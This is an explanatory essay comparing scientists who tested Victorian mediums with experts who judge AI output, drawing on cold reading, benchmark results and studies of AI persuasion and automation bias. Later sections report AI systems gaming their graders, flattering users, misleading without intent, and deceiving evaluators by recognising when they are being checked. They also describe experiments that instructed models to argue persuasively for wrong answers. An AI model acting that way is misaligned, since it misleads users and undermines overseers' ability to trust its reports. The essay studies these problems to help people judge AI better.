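The scientists who did become convinced were often less naive than Wundt suggested. Wallace secretly attached threads or thin strips of paper beneath the feet of a table that would break if Guppy or anyone else lifted it with a foot. The table rose without breaking them. He repeated the test with a cylinder of hoops and brown paper around the table to keep feet and dresses away. There was enough light to see everything, and the table rose again, though nobody has explained how.

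Wallace's other controls were much weaker. In June 1867 he invited the chemist John Hall Gladstone to a sitting with Guppy in total darkness. Everyone held hands, with matches and candles ready in case they suspected trickery. Flowers fell onto the table, including a water lily, which one of the sitters had tried and failed to buy that day. Wallace thought this too unlikely to be a coincidence. But as Sera-Shriar points out, Wallace rarely sealed the rooms, and he did not know many of the people at these sittings, any of whom could have helped the medium.

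A medium could also arrange such a coincidence. Carpenter quotes an explanation by Daniel Dunglas Home, the most famous medium of the period, who wrote at length about the frauds of others. A medium hides lilies of the valley in her dress, wonders aloud what the spirits will bring, and mentions those flowers as something too difficult to ask for. Someone in the circle then asks for them, and she protests that the spirits may not manage it. When the lilies fall on the table, the sitters believe they set the test themselves. There is no evidence that Guppy did this with the water lily, but nothing Wallace recorded rules it out.

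By the 1880s, members of the Society for Psychical Research were openly discussing how to guard against trickery and their own errors of observation and memory. The society exposed the slate-writer William Eglinton. In 1895 some of its members, including the physicists Oliver Lodge, J. J. Thomson and Lord Rayleigh, held sittings at Cambridge with the Italian medium Eusapia Palladino. Investigators caught her secretly freeing her hands from the grip of the people beside her, and the society ended its public association with her.

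Noakes argues that these physicists drew on real experience with delicate instruments, which often worked erratically and required patience. The year before the Cambridge sittings, Lodge had advised his colleagues to treat Palladino as a delicate piece of apparatus and to humour her. He wrote that a bad joint in an electrical circuit can produce deceptive readings, yet nobody would accuse the instrument of cheating. This habit is more sophisticated than the blind trust Wundt described, but it can be just as useful to a cheat because it gives the investigator an innocent explanation for suspicious behaviour. Lodge went on defending his earlier evidence for Palladino's powers even after the discovery at Cambridge.

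Noakes, Peter Lamont, Andreas Sommer and other historians see the Victorian disputes as partly about which kinds of expertise and which procedures suited the problem. On this view, it is too simple to treat the investigators as gullible men who had never thought of fraud, though that does not show that their precautions worked.

### Crookes weighs a force

William Crookes, the chemist who discovered thallium, took the most ambitious precautions. According to a statement that the Pitt Rivers Museum quotes, he insisted on holding sittings in his own house, with spectators of his choosing and whatever apparatus he liked. Home accepted, and from April 1870 gave a long series of sittings in Crookes's dining room. *Instruments to Lay Hold of Spirits* (Noakes, 2002) describes how Home worked in gaslight and let the men search him. In May 1871 Crookes brought in instruments from the laboratory next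 door and asked William Huggins, an astronomer and vice-president of the Royal Society, to help him observe.

In the main test, one end of a thin wooden board rested on a support at the edge of a table, while the other end hung from a spring balance that automatically recorded the greatest pull on it. Home put his fingers lightly on the supported end. The far end moved slowly up and down, and the balance recorded a maximum of 6½ pounds. The result seemed strange because of the way a lever works. If someone presses steadily on such a board with force F at a distance d from the support, and the balance hangs at distance L from the support, the reading rises by

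F × d / L

Pressing directly over the support adds nothing to the reading, and pressing a tenth of the way along the board would take 65 pounds of force to add 6½ pounds. As a check, Crookes stood on one foot on the supported end and jerked up and down. The balance showed only a third of the force it had registered for Home, and Crookes announced a new "psychic force".

George Stokes, the physicist who was secretary of the Royal Society, warned Crookes that the apparatus did not rule out ordinary leverage. The calculation holds only if Home's fingers stayed near the support. The balance recorded the pull at the far end, but only the people watching could say where his fingers were. Another physicist, Balfour Stewart, suggested that Home had influenced Crookes's mind, so that Crookes mistook a subjective impression for a real one. Stokes agreed to inspect the apparatus only if Home was absent,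 and apparently never inspected it.

Crookes redesigned the experiment in response to the criticism. He put a copper vessel of water between Home's hands and the board so that Home could press only on the water, and the board still moved. He then built a lever for Home to move while holding his hand well above it. Clockwork drew a smoked-glass plate past the lever, which scratched a record of its movements on the plate. This answered the objection that Crookes had imagined the movement, but the record did not show what had moved the lever.

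Crookes also tried to detect the force without a medium, reasoning that if it existed in everyone, a sufficiently delicate instrument should register it. He pumped almost all the air out of glass vessels with lightweight indicators hung inside, and the indicators moved when someone brought a finger close. Charles Darwin, who heard of this from his cousin Francis Galton, thought such an instrument would settle the question if anyone could buy one. But Crookes kept testing, and by the middle of 1873 he had tried to imitate the effect with heat, electricity and magnetism. He eventually concluded that heat from the hand explained all of it. This work led to the radiometer, a device that turns when light falls on it, and to recognition from the Royal Society, which had rejected his papers on Home.

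Crookes never retracted his findings on Home, but he corrected himself when he looked for the same force with an instrument he could test whenever he liked. This is only one case, and Home's effects may have been harder to explain for other reasons. Still, it fits the view that Crookes's expertise worked best when he alone controlled the conditions.

What Home did remains in dispute. Psi Encyclopedia's *Daniel Dunglas Home*, a sympathetic account, maintains that nobody ever detected him in fraud. His critic Frank Podmore suggested horsehair threads and collective hypnosis, explanations the account calls contrived and inadequate. Peter Lamont, in *Spiritualism and a mid-Victorian crisis of evidence* (2004), also concludes that stage conjurors could not explain Home's phenomena and that the scientists who tested him judged them real. But the absence of a known trick is weak evidence for a new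 force, especially when other researchers could not produce that force without Home. Crookes tried to limit interference in his tests while preserving Home's customary conditions, so he did not have full control even in his own house.

### Florence Cook in the cabinet

Crookes gave up more control when he investigated Florence Cook, a young medium. She would go into a dark cabinet, and a spirit called Katie King would then emerge. At a sitting in 1873, William Volckman noticed how closely the spirit resembled Cook, grabbed it and declared that it was the medium in disguise. Cook's supporters replied that Volckman had broken his agreement to behave politely, which disqualified him as an investigator. They turned to Crookes for better evidence.

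Crookes gained access through friendship. Cook let him enter the cabinet, where he said he saw the medium and the spirit side by side. He embraced the spirit and photographed it by electric light. The clergyman Charles Maurice Davies, who observed their sittings, thought this closeness had prejudiced Crookes. Crookes's access made his evidence seem stronger than Volckman's, but it depended on the goodwill of the person he was testing.

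In 1874 Crookes borrowed an electrical test that the telegraph engineer Cromwell Varley had built for Cook. The medium sat in the cabinet as part of an electric circuit, and observers outside watched a galvanometer, which measures current. If she broke the circuit to walk around as a spirit, the reading should jump. Cook performed without any suspicious jump, as did Annie Eva Fay, an American medium whom Crookes tested with an adapted version in 1875. To check the test, Varley and Crookes had invited mediums and scientific colleagues to try to escape from the circuit unnoticed, and nobody succeeded. Crookes was particularly impressed that two fellows of the Royal Society had failed, since they knew more about precision instruments than the mediums did.

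That inference was mistaken because a physicist can know how a galvanometer works and still have no practice in slipping out of restraints while someone watches, which takes a different kind of knowledge. Carpenter and several conjurors said publicly that Cook and Fay had passed Crookes's tests by sleight of hand. Crookes stood by his results but largely stopped such work after mid-1875.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

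Psychologists have since studied what separates a well-founded expert judgement from a merely confident one. Daniel Kahneman was known for demonstrating errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for studying how fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree, but after comparing their views for several years, they found that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) treats skilled intuition as recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory, and the expert recalls the answer from it.

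Knowing the subject can protect experts only if the setting offers reliable cues, meaning signs with a stable connection to what is true or what will happen next. Experts must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although they could not at first explain how. Babies who are becoming ill show early signs, and the nurses had seen many such babies. By contrast, experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, because the events were too complex to predict.

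An expert's confidence is a poor guide to which kind of judgement they are making. It often depends on how consistent the available information is, even if that information is flimsy. An expert can also be good at one task and poor at a closely related one. Auditors, for instance, may be skilled with hard figures such as unpaid bills but much less skilled at judging signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein took this example from a personal communication by the psychologist James Shanteau, so it is more an illustration than a finding, but Crookes faced the same difficulty with Cook.

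People can become skilled even against an opponent who bluffs. Kahneman and Klein include poker and warfare among the settings where people can learn to make better decisions. A poker player sees some of the opponents' hands and finds out at the end of the night who won, but a sitter convinced by Slade usually never learned how the writing had got onto the slate. Faraday's pointer was so effective because it showed sitters immediately when their hands were pushing the table, which they could not feel.

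### What this predicts for judges of AI output

An AI system writes everything the reviewer reads, including the features experts usually rely on to recognise good work. Suppose half the answers to a set of medical questions are sound. Human authors cite precise figures and use the correct terms in 80% of their sound answers and 20% of their unsound ones, so a physician who sees those features can be 80% confident that an answer is sound. If a system has learned to include them in 80% of its unsound answers too, an answer with these features has only a 50% chance of being sound, but a physician who relies on old habits will still feel 80% sure.

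Experts should do well when they check an answer against something the system does not control, as when a physician looks up a dose or an engineer runs the code. They should be less reliable when they judge an answer by its general quality, or when it concerns a part of the subject in which they have had little practice. A programmer whose tests fail within seconds should learn a system's typical mistakes faster than a doctor who never hears what became of the patient. Even that skill may go out of date when the developer releases a new version. Experts' stated confidence will not reliably show which of their judgements are good.

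Kahneman and Klein also cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. They call this automation bias, a term that also covers accepting a machine's advice when one's own knowledge should overrule it. This bias could keep experts from using what they know. However, Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuitive judgement and did not study chatbots, so only experiments that give experts AI advice can show how large any of these effects are.

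Feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them, and their illness seemed to confirm his predictions. A doctor who tells a sycophantic system which diagnosis they suspect, then counts its agreement as a second opinion, makes a similar mistake.

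## The case that a language model is too unlike a medium

Baldur Bjarnason, a software developer who writes about his industry, made the boldest comparison between chatbots and mediums in his 2023 essay *The LLMentalist Effect*. (The title joins LLM, or large language model, to "mentalist", a performer who pretends to read minds.) He argued that a chatbot seems intelligent for the same reason that a medium seems to know about a stranger's dead father. The essay's main conclusion has turned out to be wrong, but part of its reasoning still holds.

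### A cold reading, step by step

Suppose a medium at a public sitting tells a row of ten people that she has an older man with her, that his name begins with J or G, and that he had trouble with his chest. If one person in five has lost someone who fits this description, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of the ten has. A woman looks up, and the medium turns to her as if the message had been for her all along. The woman says that her father was named George and died of a heart attack.

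The medium says the woman's father is showing her something of his that the woman kept. Most bereaved people keep something, and the woman says it must be his watch. "You don't wear it, do you?" asks the medium. If the woman says no, the medium can reply that her father knows she is keeping it safe, and if she says yes, that he is glad to see it on her wrist. The medium adds that the woman is generous but has learned to be careful whom she trusts, which covers two opposite traits and would please almost anybody. The medium also mentions a trip to the sea and a quarrel over money, but drops both when the woman looks blank.

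The woman herself supplied the details about George, his heart and his watch, but afterwards she tells her friends that the medium knew them. The medium made vague statements and the woman connected them to her own life, a habit that psychologists call subjective validation. She also forgot the guesses that failed.

### Bjarnason's chatbot

Bjarnason divided the medium's performance into six stages and matched each with a stage in using a chatbot.

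| Stage | Public reading | Chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Believers come and most sceptics stay away | Enthusiasts keep using it and sceptics give up |
| Setting | Everyone has heard that spirits are faint and make mistakes | Publicity promises near-human intelligence, and "it's early days" excuses the errors |
| Opening | A broad statement finds someone it fits | The user's request supplies the context |
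| First test | The sitter reacts, so the medium goes on | The reply seems specific to the user, who goes on |
| Loop | Each answer gives the medium material for the next guess | Each message gives the model more text to match |
| Result | The sitter believes in the medium's powers | The user believes that the chatbot thinks |

The comparison depends on the model's replies being generic, which Bjarnason did not measure. He held that a language model produces only a statistically likely continuation of the user's text, which the user mistakes for an answer to their particular problem. He also suspected that RLHF makes this worse, because raters with little time and no special knowledge would reward answers that sounded accurate, and training would then favour the kinds of statement that mediums use. He thought the industry had done this by accident.

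He saw two possible explanations for the impression of intelligence. Either the industry had accidentally made a new kind of mind on unknown principles, or the intelligence was an illusion in the user. He chose the illusion, and compared relying on a chatbot for analysis to phoning a psychic. About a year later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, endorsed the essay as "damning and correct" in *LLMs aren’t very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*

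### An ability that needs no audience

That conclusion no longer stands, because a cold reading works only if somebody finds meaning in it, and models now do well on tests that don't depend on anyone's impression. One of these tests is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without stating the rules or the goal. The system has to explore, work out the goal, and then achieve it.

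In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on this test with one harness and 70.3% with another, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model, which determines what tools the model can use and what is retained between requests. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The adapted one preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis of an earlier model in the series. That earlier model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

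The 70.3% is fairer for comparing different companies' models, but the 100% better shows what GPT-6.2 Astra can do when it does not have to keep rebuilding its train of thought. An illusion in the user could not have produced either score. Fluent writing does not earn points on this test, since several other models in ARC Prize's *Results* from that autumn scored below 6%.

Bjarnason also left out a third explanation, that a system can solve hard problems whether or not it has anything like a mind. Marcus has since changed his view somewhat. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he found the earlier model impressive and noted several reports that it was a genuine advance, although he thought the key question was how robust its abilities were.

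### The listener's share

Bjarnason's account of how listeners persuade themselves does not depend on his claim about ability. A capable system can also produce loose statements, and a user can still make them fit.

A physician might ask a chatbot about a tired 58-year-old patient and receive a list of eight possible causes. One is an underactive thyroid, which she already half suspected, and a blood test confirms it. She remembers that the chatbot got the diagnosis right and forgets the other seven causes, much as a medium's client forgets the wrong guesses. But the same list would have suited most tired patients of that age, and she picked out the right entry and ordered the test herself.

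Bjarnason claimed that intelligence gives no protection against this and can even make it worse, because clever people invent explanations for whatever has impressed them. He cited no experiment, but the idea plausibly applies to domain experts. A vague recommendation to "consider the patient's overall cardiac risk" means little to a lay reader, but a cardiologist can think of several sensible things it might mean and may credit the system with the best of them. The same knowledge helps the cardiologist spot a definite error, so expertise could protect against precise mistakes while making vague advice look better than it is.

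A story in his essay suggests how to separate the two contributions. A postgraduate student kept practising astrology because his clients found his readings amazingly accurate. He later realised that he had cast one client's horoscope completely wrongly, yet that client had been as delighted as the others. The client's delight therefore could not have come from the horoscope's accuracy. A physician could run a similar test deliberately by having a colleague mix in replies that the system wrote about other patients. If those replies seem just as apt, the physician is reading the aptness into them.

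Self-selection, one of the six stages, matters less in expert review. People choose to attend a séance, but an employer or a public body can appoint a reviewer who dislikes chatbots.

### Real ability, unevenly spread

The most obvious difference between a medium and a language model is that the model can do much of what it appears to do. This makes the model more useful but, in an important respect, harder to judge.

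After Eusapia Palladino was exposed at Cambridge, the Society for Psychical Research dropped her, while Oliver Lodge defended his earlier evidence. The Society had better reasons, because one detected trick is a good reason to doubt everything else a medium has done. Lodge's reasoning would be sound for a language model, though, because a model can be wrong about one drug and right about another. A judge therefore has to assess each answer separately rather than rely on a single exposure.

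*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, measured how uneven the ability is by giving 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. For one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. For another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants.

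Kelly and colleagues distinguish a model's ceiling, what it can do at least once in several attempts, from its floor, what it does every time. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time. When one success in several attempts was enough, all five reached 100%. When they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and the variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between ceiling and floor ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

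Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best floor, 92.4%. So the model could not be relied on for about one in 13 families of easy questions, even though it had completed every unexplained environment in ARC-AGI-3.

These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had already got it wrong, and they deliberately chose failures that would look absurd. Most of the errors (73%) were in visual perception, where giving models more time to reason helped much less than it did with text. A reviewer who knows this can check more carefully anything the system has read from an image.

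Without such knowledge, people are likely to judge a model as they would a colleague. Someone who can solve research problems in mathematics can almost certainly count mugs, so inferring the easy skill from the hard one is reasonable with people. Marcus calls the mistake of doing this with AI the fallacy of composition, which means assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* he accused enthusiasts of this mistake, while agreeing that the model was amazing.

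An expert can make the same mistake while checking conscientiously. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time about common drugs and 80% of the time about rare interactions between them. A pharmacist who checks 40 answers about common drugs has a 67% chance of finding no errors. If she then accepts the system's answers about rare interactions, about one in five will be wrong. Her checks gave her good evidence for trusting the system about common drugs, but not about rare interactions. The exam by Kelly and colleagues shows that such unevenness exists, but they tested no human judges, so it doesn't show how far people extend their trust from one part of a subject to another.

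Checking also seems like a waste of time when a model is usually right. If one answer in 50 is wrong and each check takes ten minutes, a reviewer will spend an average of more than eight hours to find each error. By contrast, anyone who sat with Slade and knew what to look for could expect to find a trick within an hour.

### Deception without a deceiver

Slade had to know which slate he had prepared, but a language model trained on approval can mislead people without any plan to do so. The astrologer in Bjarnason's story is a closer parallel, because he believed in his horoscopes and learned from his clients' reactions to give readings that pleased them.

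The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described something similar in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra "seems very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which might not match what the user wanted. This is his impression rather than a measurement, but it shows how a system could satisfy its grader to the user's detriment without anyone having intended it.

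The absence of a plan makes one part of the judge's task easier. A medium waited until the sitter looked away, but if a system has no plan, its errors are not concentrated in the answers that nobody will check, so a random sample gives a fair estimate of how often it goes wrong. However, the judge also loses clues like the excuses and throat-clearing that helped Ray Lankester catch Slade. A chatbot may present an invented reference as smoothly as a real one, and questioning its motives will not help the judge tell them apart.

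However, an overseer cannot assume that the system has no plan, as the deception in AISI's July 2026 evaluation showed. If a system can recognise when someone is checking its work, even a random sample may give too favourable a picture.

### Checking the answer

Most sittings with a medium left only people's memories, which were often also the only evidence of how closely anyone had watched. A chatbot leaves a record of its exact words, so a physician can put an answer aside, look up the dose the next morning, and show the whole exchange to a colleague who was not there. This makes the judge's task much easier. Some kinds of output are easier still to check, because an engineer can run code and a computer can verify every step of a formal proof.

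Checking answers helps least with the questions for which people most need an expert. A doctor can't look up whether to tell a frightened patient about a small risk, or whether an unusual case justifies departing from the guidelines. Marcus suspects that the newest models perform best in areas where answers can be verified. If so, their most impressive results come from the areas where an expert's opinion matters least, and an excellent record in mathematics is a poor reason to trust a model's judgement about how to treat a patient.

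### Running it again

An evaluator can ask a language model the same question a hundred times, starting afresh each time, and change one detail to see what difference it makes. Nobody could do this with a medium, who remembered the last sitting and had learned from it. A medium could also refuse to repeat a performance and blame the spirits, and Uri Geller could decline to attempt a feat.

A physician who suspects flattery can use the same method. She describes a case and says she thinks it is pneumonia. Then she opens a new conversation, gives the same facts, and says she thinks it is heart failure. If the system agrees with her both times, its agreement does not count as a second opinion. She should run each version more than once, because the answers can also vary by chance.

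Repetition makes the task easier only for someone who has time for it. A doctor in a clinic usually asks once, so the model's worst answers matter more than its best. The result may also not hold in another setting. GPT-6.2 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differed by 30 points because of a change in the surrounding software, so a hospital that installs a model in its own records system may find it noticeably better or worse than the version its reviewers tested.

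### Who controls the room

In a well-run test of an AI system, the evaluator chooses the questions and the conditions. This control makes the judge's task easier, and Slade's sitters had nothing like it. ARC Prize, for example, ran the earlier GPT-6 Astra under both harnesses and published both results, although the lower one was much less flattering to OpenAI.

But developers still have some of the control that mediums had, because they decide who may use a new model before its release. Marcus complained that enthusiasts had received an early look at GPT-6 Astra and sceptics had not, much as William Carpenter had complained about whom mediums admitted to séances. An early reviewer may be honest and still belong to a group that the developer selected for its enthusiasm.

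In everyday use, the user chooses the topic and can stop at any time, but also volunteers most of what a cold reader would have to fish for. People tell a chatbot their job, what they have already concluded and what they hope to hear. The medium in the invented reading couldn't use the name of the woman's father until she revealed it, but a lawyer who pastes in a draft and writes "I think this argument is strong" has shown in the first message which answer would be flattering.

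### The gaming problem

Experts who study feeling in animals face an unusually pure form of this difficulty. Since an animal cannot report that it is in pain, researchers look for behaviour that pain would explain better than reflex does, such as tending a wound. Hermit crabs given a small electric shock are more likely to abandon a shell of a kind they dislike than one they prefer, which suggests that they weigh the shock against the shell's value.

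A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including descriptions of pain, grief and pleasure and the scientific literature on how to detect them. It can therefore reproduce the signs a specialist looks for, whether or not it feels anything. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem. It can arise without any intent to deceive. If text that expresses feeling is common in the training data, or pleases the people who rate the model's answers, the model will tend to produce it.

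A crab's behaviour can be evidence of pain because the crab has not read the criteria for pain, so a biologist can study it with the trust that Wiener thought appropriate to nature. When a chatbot describes giving up a reward to avoid pain, the description could come from pain or from the human writing on which the model was trained. Knowing more about the signs of pain does not help the biologist tell which.

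The gaming problem removes one kind of evidence about whether language models feel anything, but it does not show that they feel nothing. Andrews and Birch suggest looking beneath a system's behaviour for features of its information processing that it could not have copied from text. That would require people who understand how the model works internally as well as people who understand animals, and there is no agreed list of features to look for.

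## Whether subject knowledge reduces persuasion by AI

Nobody compared how often Slade fooled scientists and lay people. Such a comparison is easy with language models, because a researcher can instruct a model to argue for a wrong answer and record who accepts it. Several teams have now done this or something similar. Their measures of expertise range from a student's own estimate of how much physics she knows to more than ten years of clinical practice, which may partly explain why their results disagree.

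### Five conversations with an advisor

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on whether people learn to distrust a system that keeps misleading them. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth scaled down to the same size. The researchers had picked questions that people find hard, and students in the first two experiments got about 49% right, roughly what guessing would give.

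Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth). The researchers told the model to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could and allowed it to make things up. Depending on the participant's group, the assigned answer was right for all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, the advisor always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched.

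In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation (ground-truth feedback). The 128 students in the second experiment never saw it. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about. The third experiment had 420 students, some with feedback and some without. The advisor's task was harder in this experiment because the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. In the fourth, 263 adults from an online panel made the decisions, all with feedback, and some of them talked to another participant instead of a model.

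The table gives the share of participants who switched to the model's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Participant's first answer to the fifth question | Feedback | Model right on all four earlier questions | Right on two | Right on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Confident and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
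| 3 | Confident and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Confident, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Students who saw the correct answers came to rely less on a model that was repeatedly wrong, though 61% still followed it when they felt unsure. Among students who didn't see the correct answers, the model's record had no detectable effect. In the third experiment, 48% of these students abandoned a correct answer they were confident in to follow a model that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, compared with 38% for a model that had always been right. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

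Much of the persuasion came from the conversation itself. In the third experiment, 42% of students who talked to the model switched answers, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. The model was also more persuasive than human advisors in the fourth experiment, where participants ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the advisors 65% of the time across all conversations. On the last question, human advisors were much less persuasive when they had to defend a false answer (33%, compared with 65% for a true one). The gap for the model was smaller (63% compared with 78%) and could be due to chance.

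Trust in the model started high. In the fourth experiment, 83% of participants who disagreed with it in their first conversation came to agree with it, although it had no track record yet. A good track record raised that share only slightly.

Some participants seem to have noticed false claims without becoming warier of the model that made them. The students in the second experiment received no feedback, yet on the first four questions the always-wrong model persuaded them in only 53% of disagreements, compared with 83% for the always-right model. By the fifth question the two were equally persuasive. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to reject a particular claim but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

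Even the students who had feedback did not always act on their doubts. After the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, although most of them had just followed it. The model had been instructed to mislead them, but they thought honest mistakes were about as likely to explain its errors.

### Expertise and effortful thinking

The participants rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. The ratings had some basis, since people who rated themselves higher in a subject answered questions about it more accurately and confidently. But they were no harder to persuade in any one subject or overall, and in probability they were slightly easier to persuade.

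Need for cognition, a disposition to engage in effortful thinking, was a better predictor of resistance. The first three experiments measured it with a questionnaire. Someone one standard deviation above the average, or higher than about 84% of people, was about four percentage points less likely to switch, which is a small effect. The researchers tested ten traits. After they corrected for the number of tests, need for cognition clearly predicted how far people's confidence moved, but its link to whether they switched narrowly missed statistical significance. Jones and colleagues conclude that willingness to think carefully about an argument may help more than expertise in its subject.

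Other results in the same paper suggest that knowledge does reduce persuasion. The researchers pooled the conversations in which the model's record could not have affected the outcome. Among people whose first answer was right, they estimated that the model would persuade 82% of those who were 50% confident but only 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among those whose first answer was wrong, confidence made much less difference (83% and 77%). Unlike the conversations, the one-line messages moved people from right answers to wrong ones as easily as the reverse, perhaps because they gave no reasons that an informed reader could find fault with.

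The way the researchers chose the questions likely explains why expertise did not make people harder to persuade. They picked each person's five questions according to that person's own confidence. Suppose one student knows 25 of the 30 answers and another knows five. In the first two experiments, both would end on a question they felt unsure about. In the third, both would end on one they felt sure of and had got right. This removes an expert's most obvious advantage, which is knowing more of the answers to begin with. The result suggests that when two people are about equally sure, the one who claims more expertise is no harder to persuade. The experiments did not test whether a physicist who reads a hundred answers about physics would accept as many false ones as a lay reader.

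The experiments also included few experts. Participants rated their own expertise, and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced". The first three samples were students at one American university, with an average age of about 21, and the fourth was a general online panel. Nobody paid them for accuracy, so some may have given in because little depended on the answer. Confidence was also a poor guide to knowledge on these questions, since 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

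Most research on persuasion by AI has studied similar groups of people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that properly compared models with human persuaders. All seven recruited participants from online panels. On average, the models and the human persuaders were equally persuasive, but the studies did not test whether professionals are harder to persuade about their own field.

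### Investors and three drug companies

A study of investors gives some support to the opposite view. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The researchers used real companies with the names removed, and chose them so that any ranking was defensible. Each participant then discussed the choice with the language model GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again. The model argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the participant thought.

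The study mainly tested personalisation. For half of the participants, the model tied its arguments to their job, age, income and values, while using the same facts about the companies as it did for the others. In this group 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others. They also reported feeling more influenced, but their ratings of the model's correctness, intelligence and trustworthiness, and of the quality of its answers, were not detectably higher. A form that only collects reviewers' ratings of a system's answers could therefore miss the system's influence on their decisions.

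The researchers also compared the 88 participants who called themselves advanced or expert investors with the 152 who called themselves beginners or intermediate. In the more expert group, 39% changed their ranking, compared with 52% in the less expert group. On a measure of movement towards the model's ranking, with a maximum of 4, the more expert group scored 0.96 and the less expert group 1.40.

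The two groups differed in the same direction on every measure of behaviour, but none of these differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Three differences in the participants' own reports did. Less expert investors felt more influenced and gained more confidence from the conversation (8.8 points on a 100-point scale, against 4.0 for the experts). The experts rated the model higher for honesty and ethics, so they were not simply more suspicious of it.

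The investors all judged the same three companies regardless of how confident they were, so knowledge could affect the results more than in the study by Jones and colleagues. But this study did not measure whether the experts judged better. There was no correct ranking, so an expert who ignored a good argument counted as resistant, as did one who rejected a bad argument. Rahman and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory, and here too the participants rated their own expertise.

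### Radiologists and a simulated AI system

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists received suggestions from what they believed was an AI system but was in fact a simulation. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

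| Radiologists' experience | Images read correctly when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to read the image correctly, but they still misread more than half of those images. The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was.

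These suggestions came without any argument. The radiologists were showing automation bias. The size of the drop needs careful interpretation, though, because the radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so the gap between the two columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers the comparison between levels of experience sound but warns against applying the percentages directly to practice, because the radiologists were not using a real product.

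*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a smaller study of brain scans, found a similar pattern. Nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI, which had marked an aneurysm on some scans that had none. Without the AI, inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings, but with its false marks they did so in only 7. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Each result depends on very few people, since the nine readers were spread over three levels of experience. Still, radiologists read thousands of scans, and that kind of practice is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

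### Physicians given planted errors

A language model can also give reasons for its advice, and the reasons for a wrong diagnosis may sound as good as those for a right one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether training helps. The 44 physicians, all registered in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as the usual medical sources.

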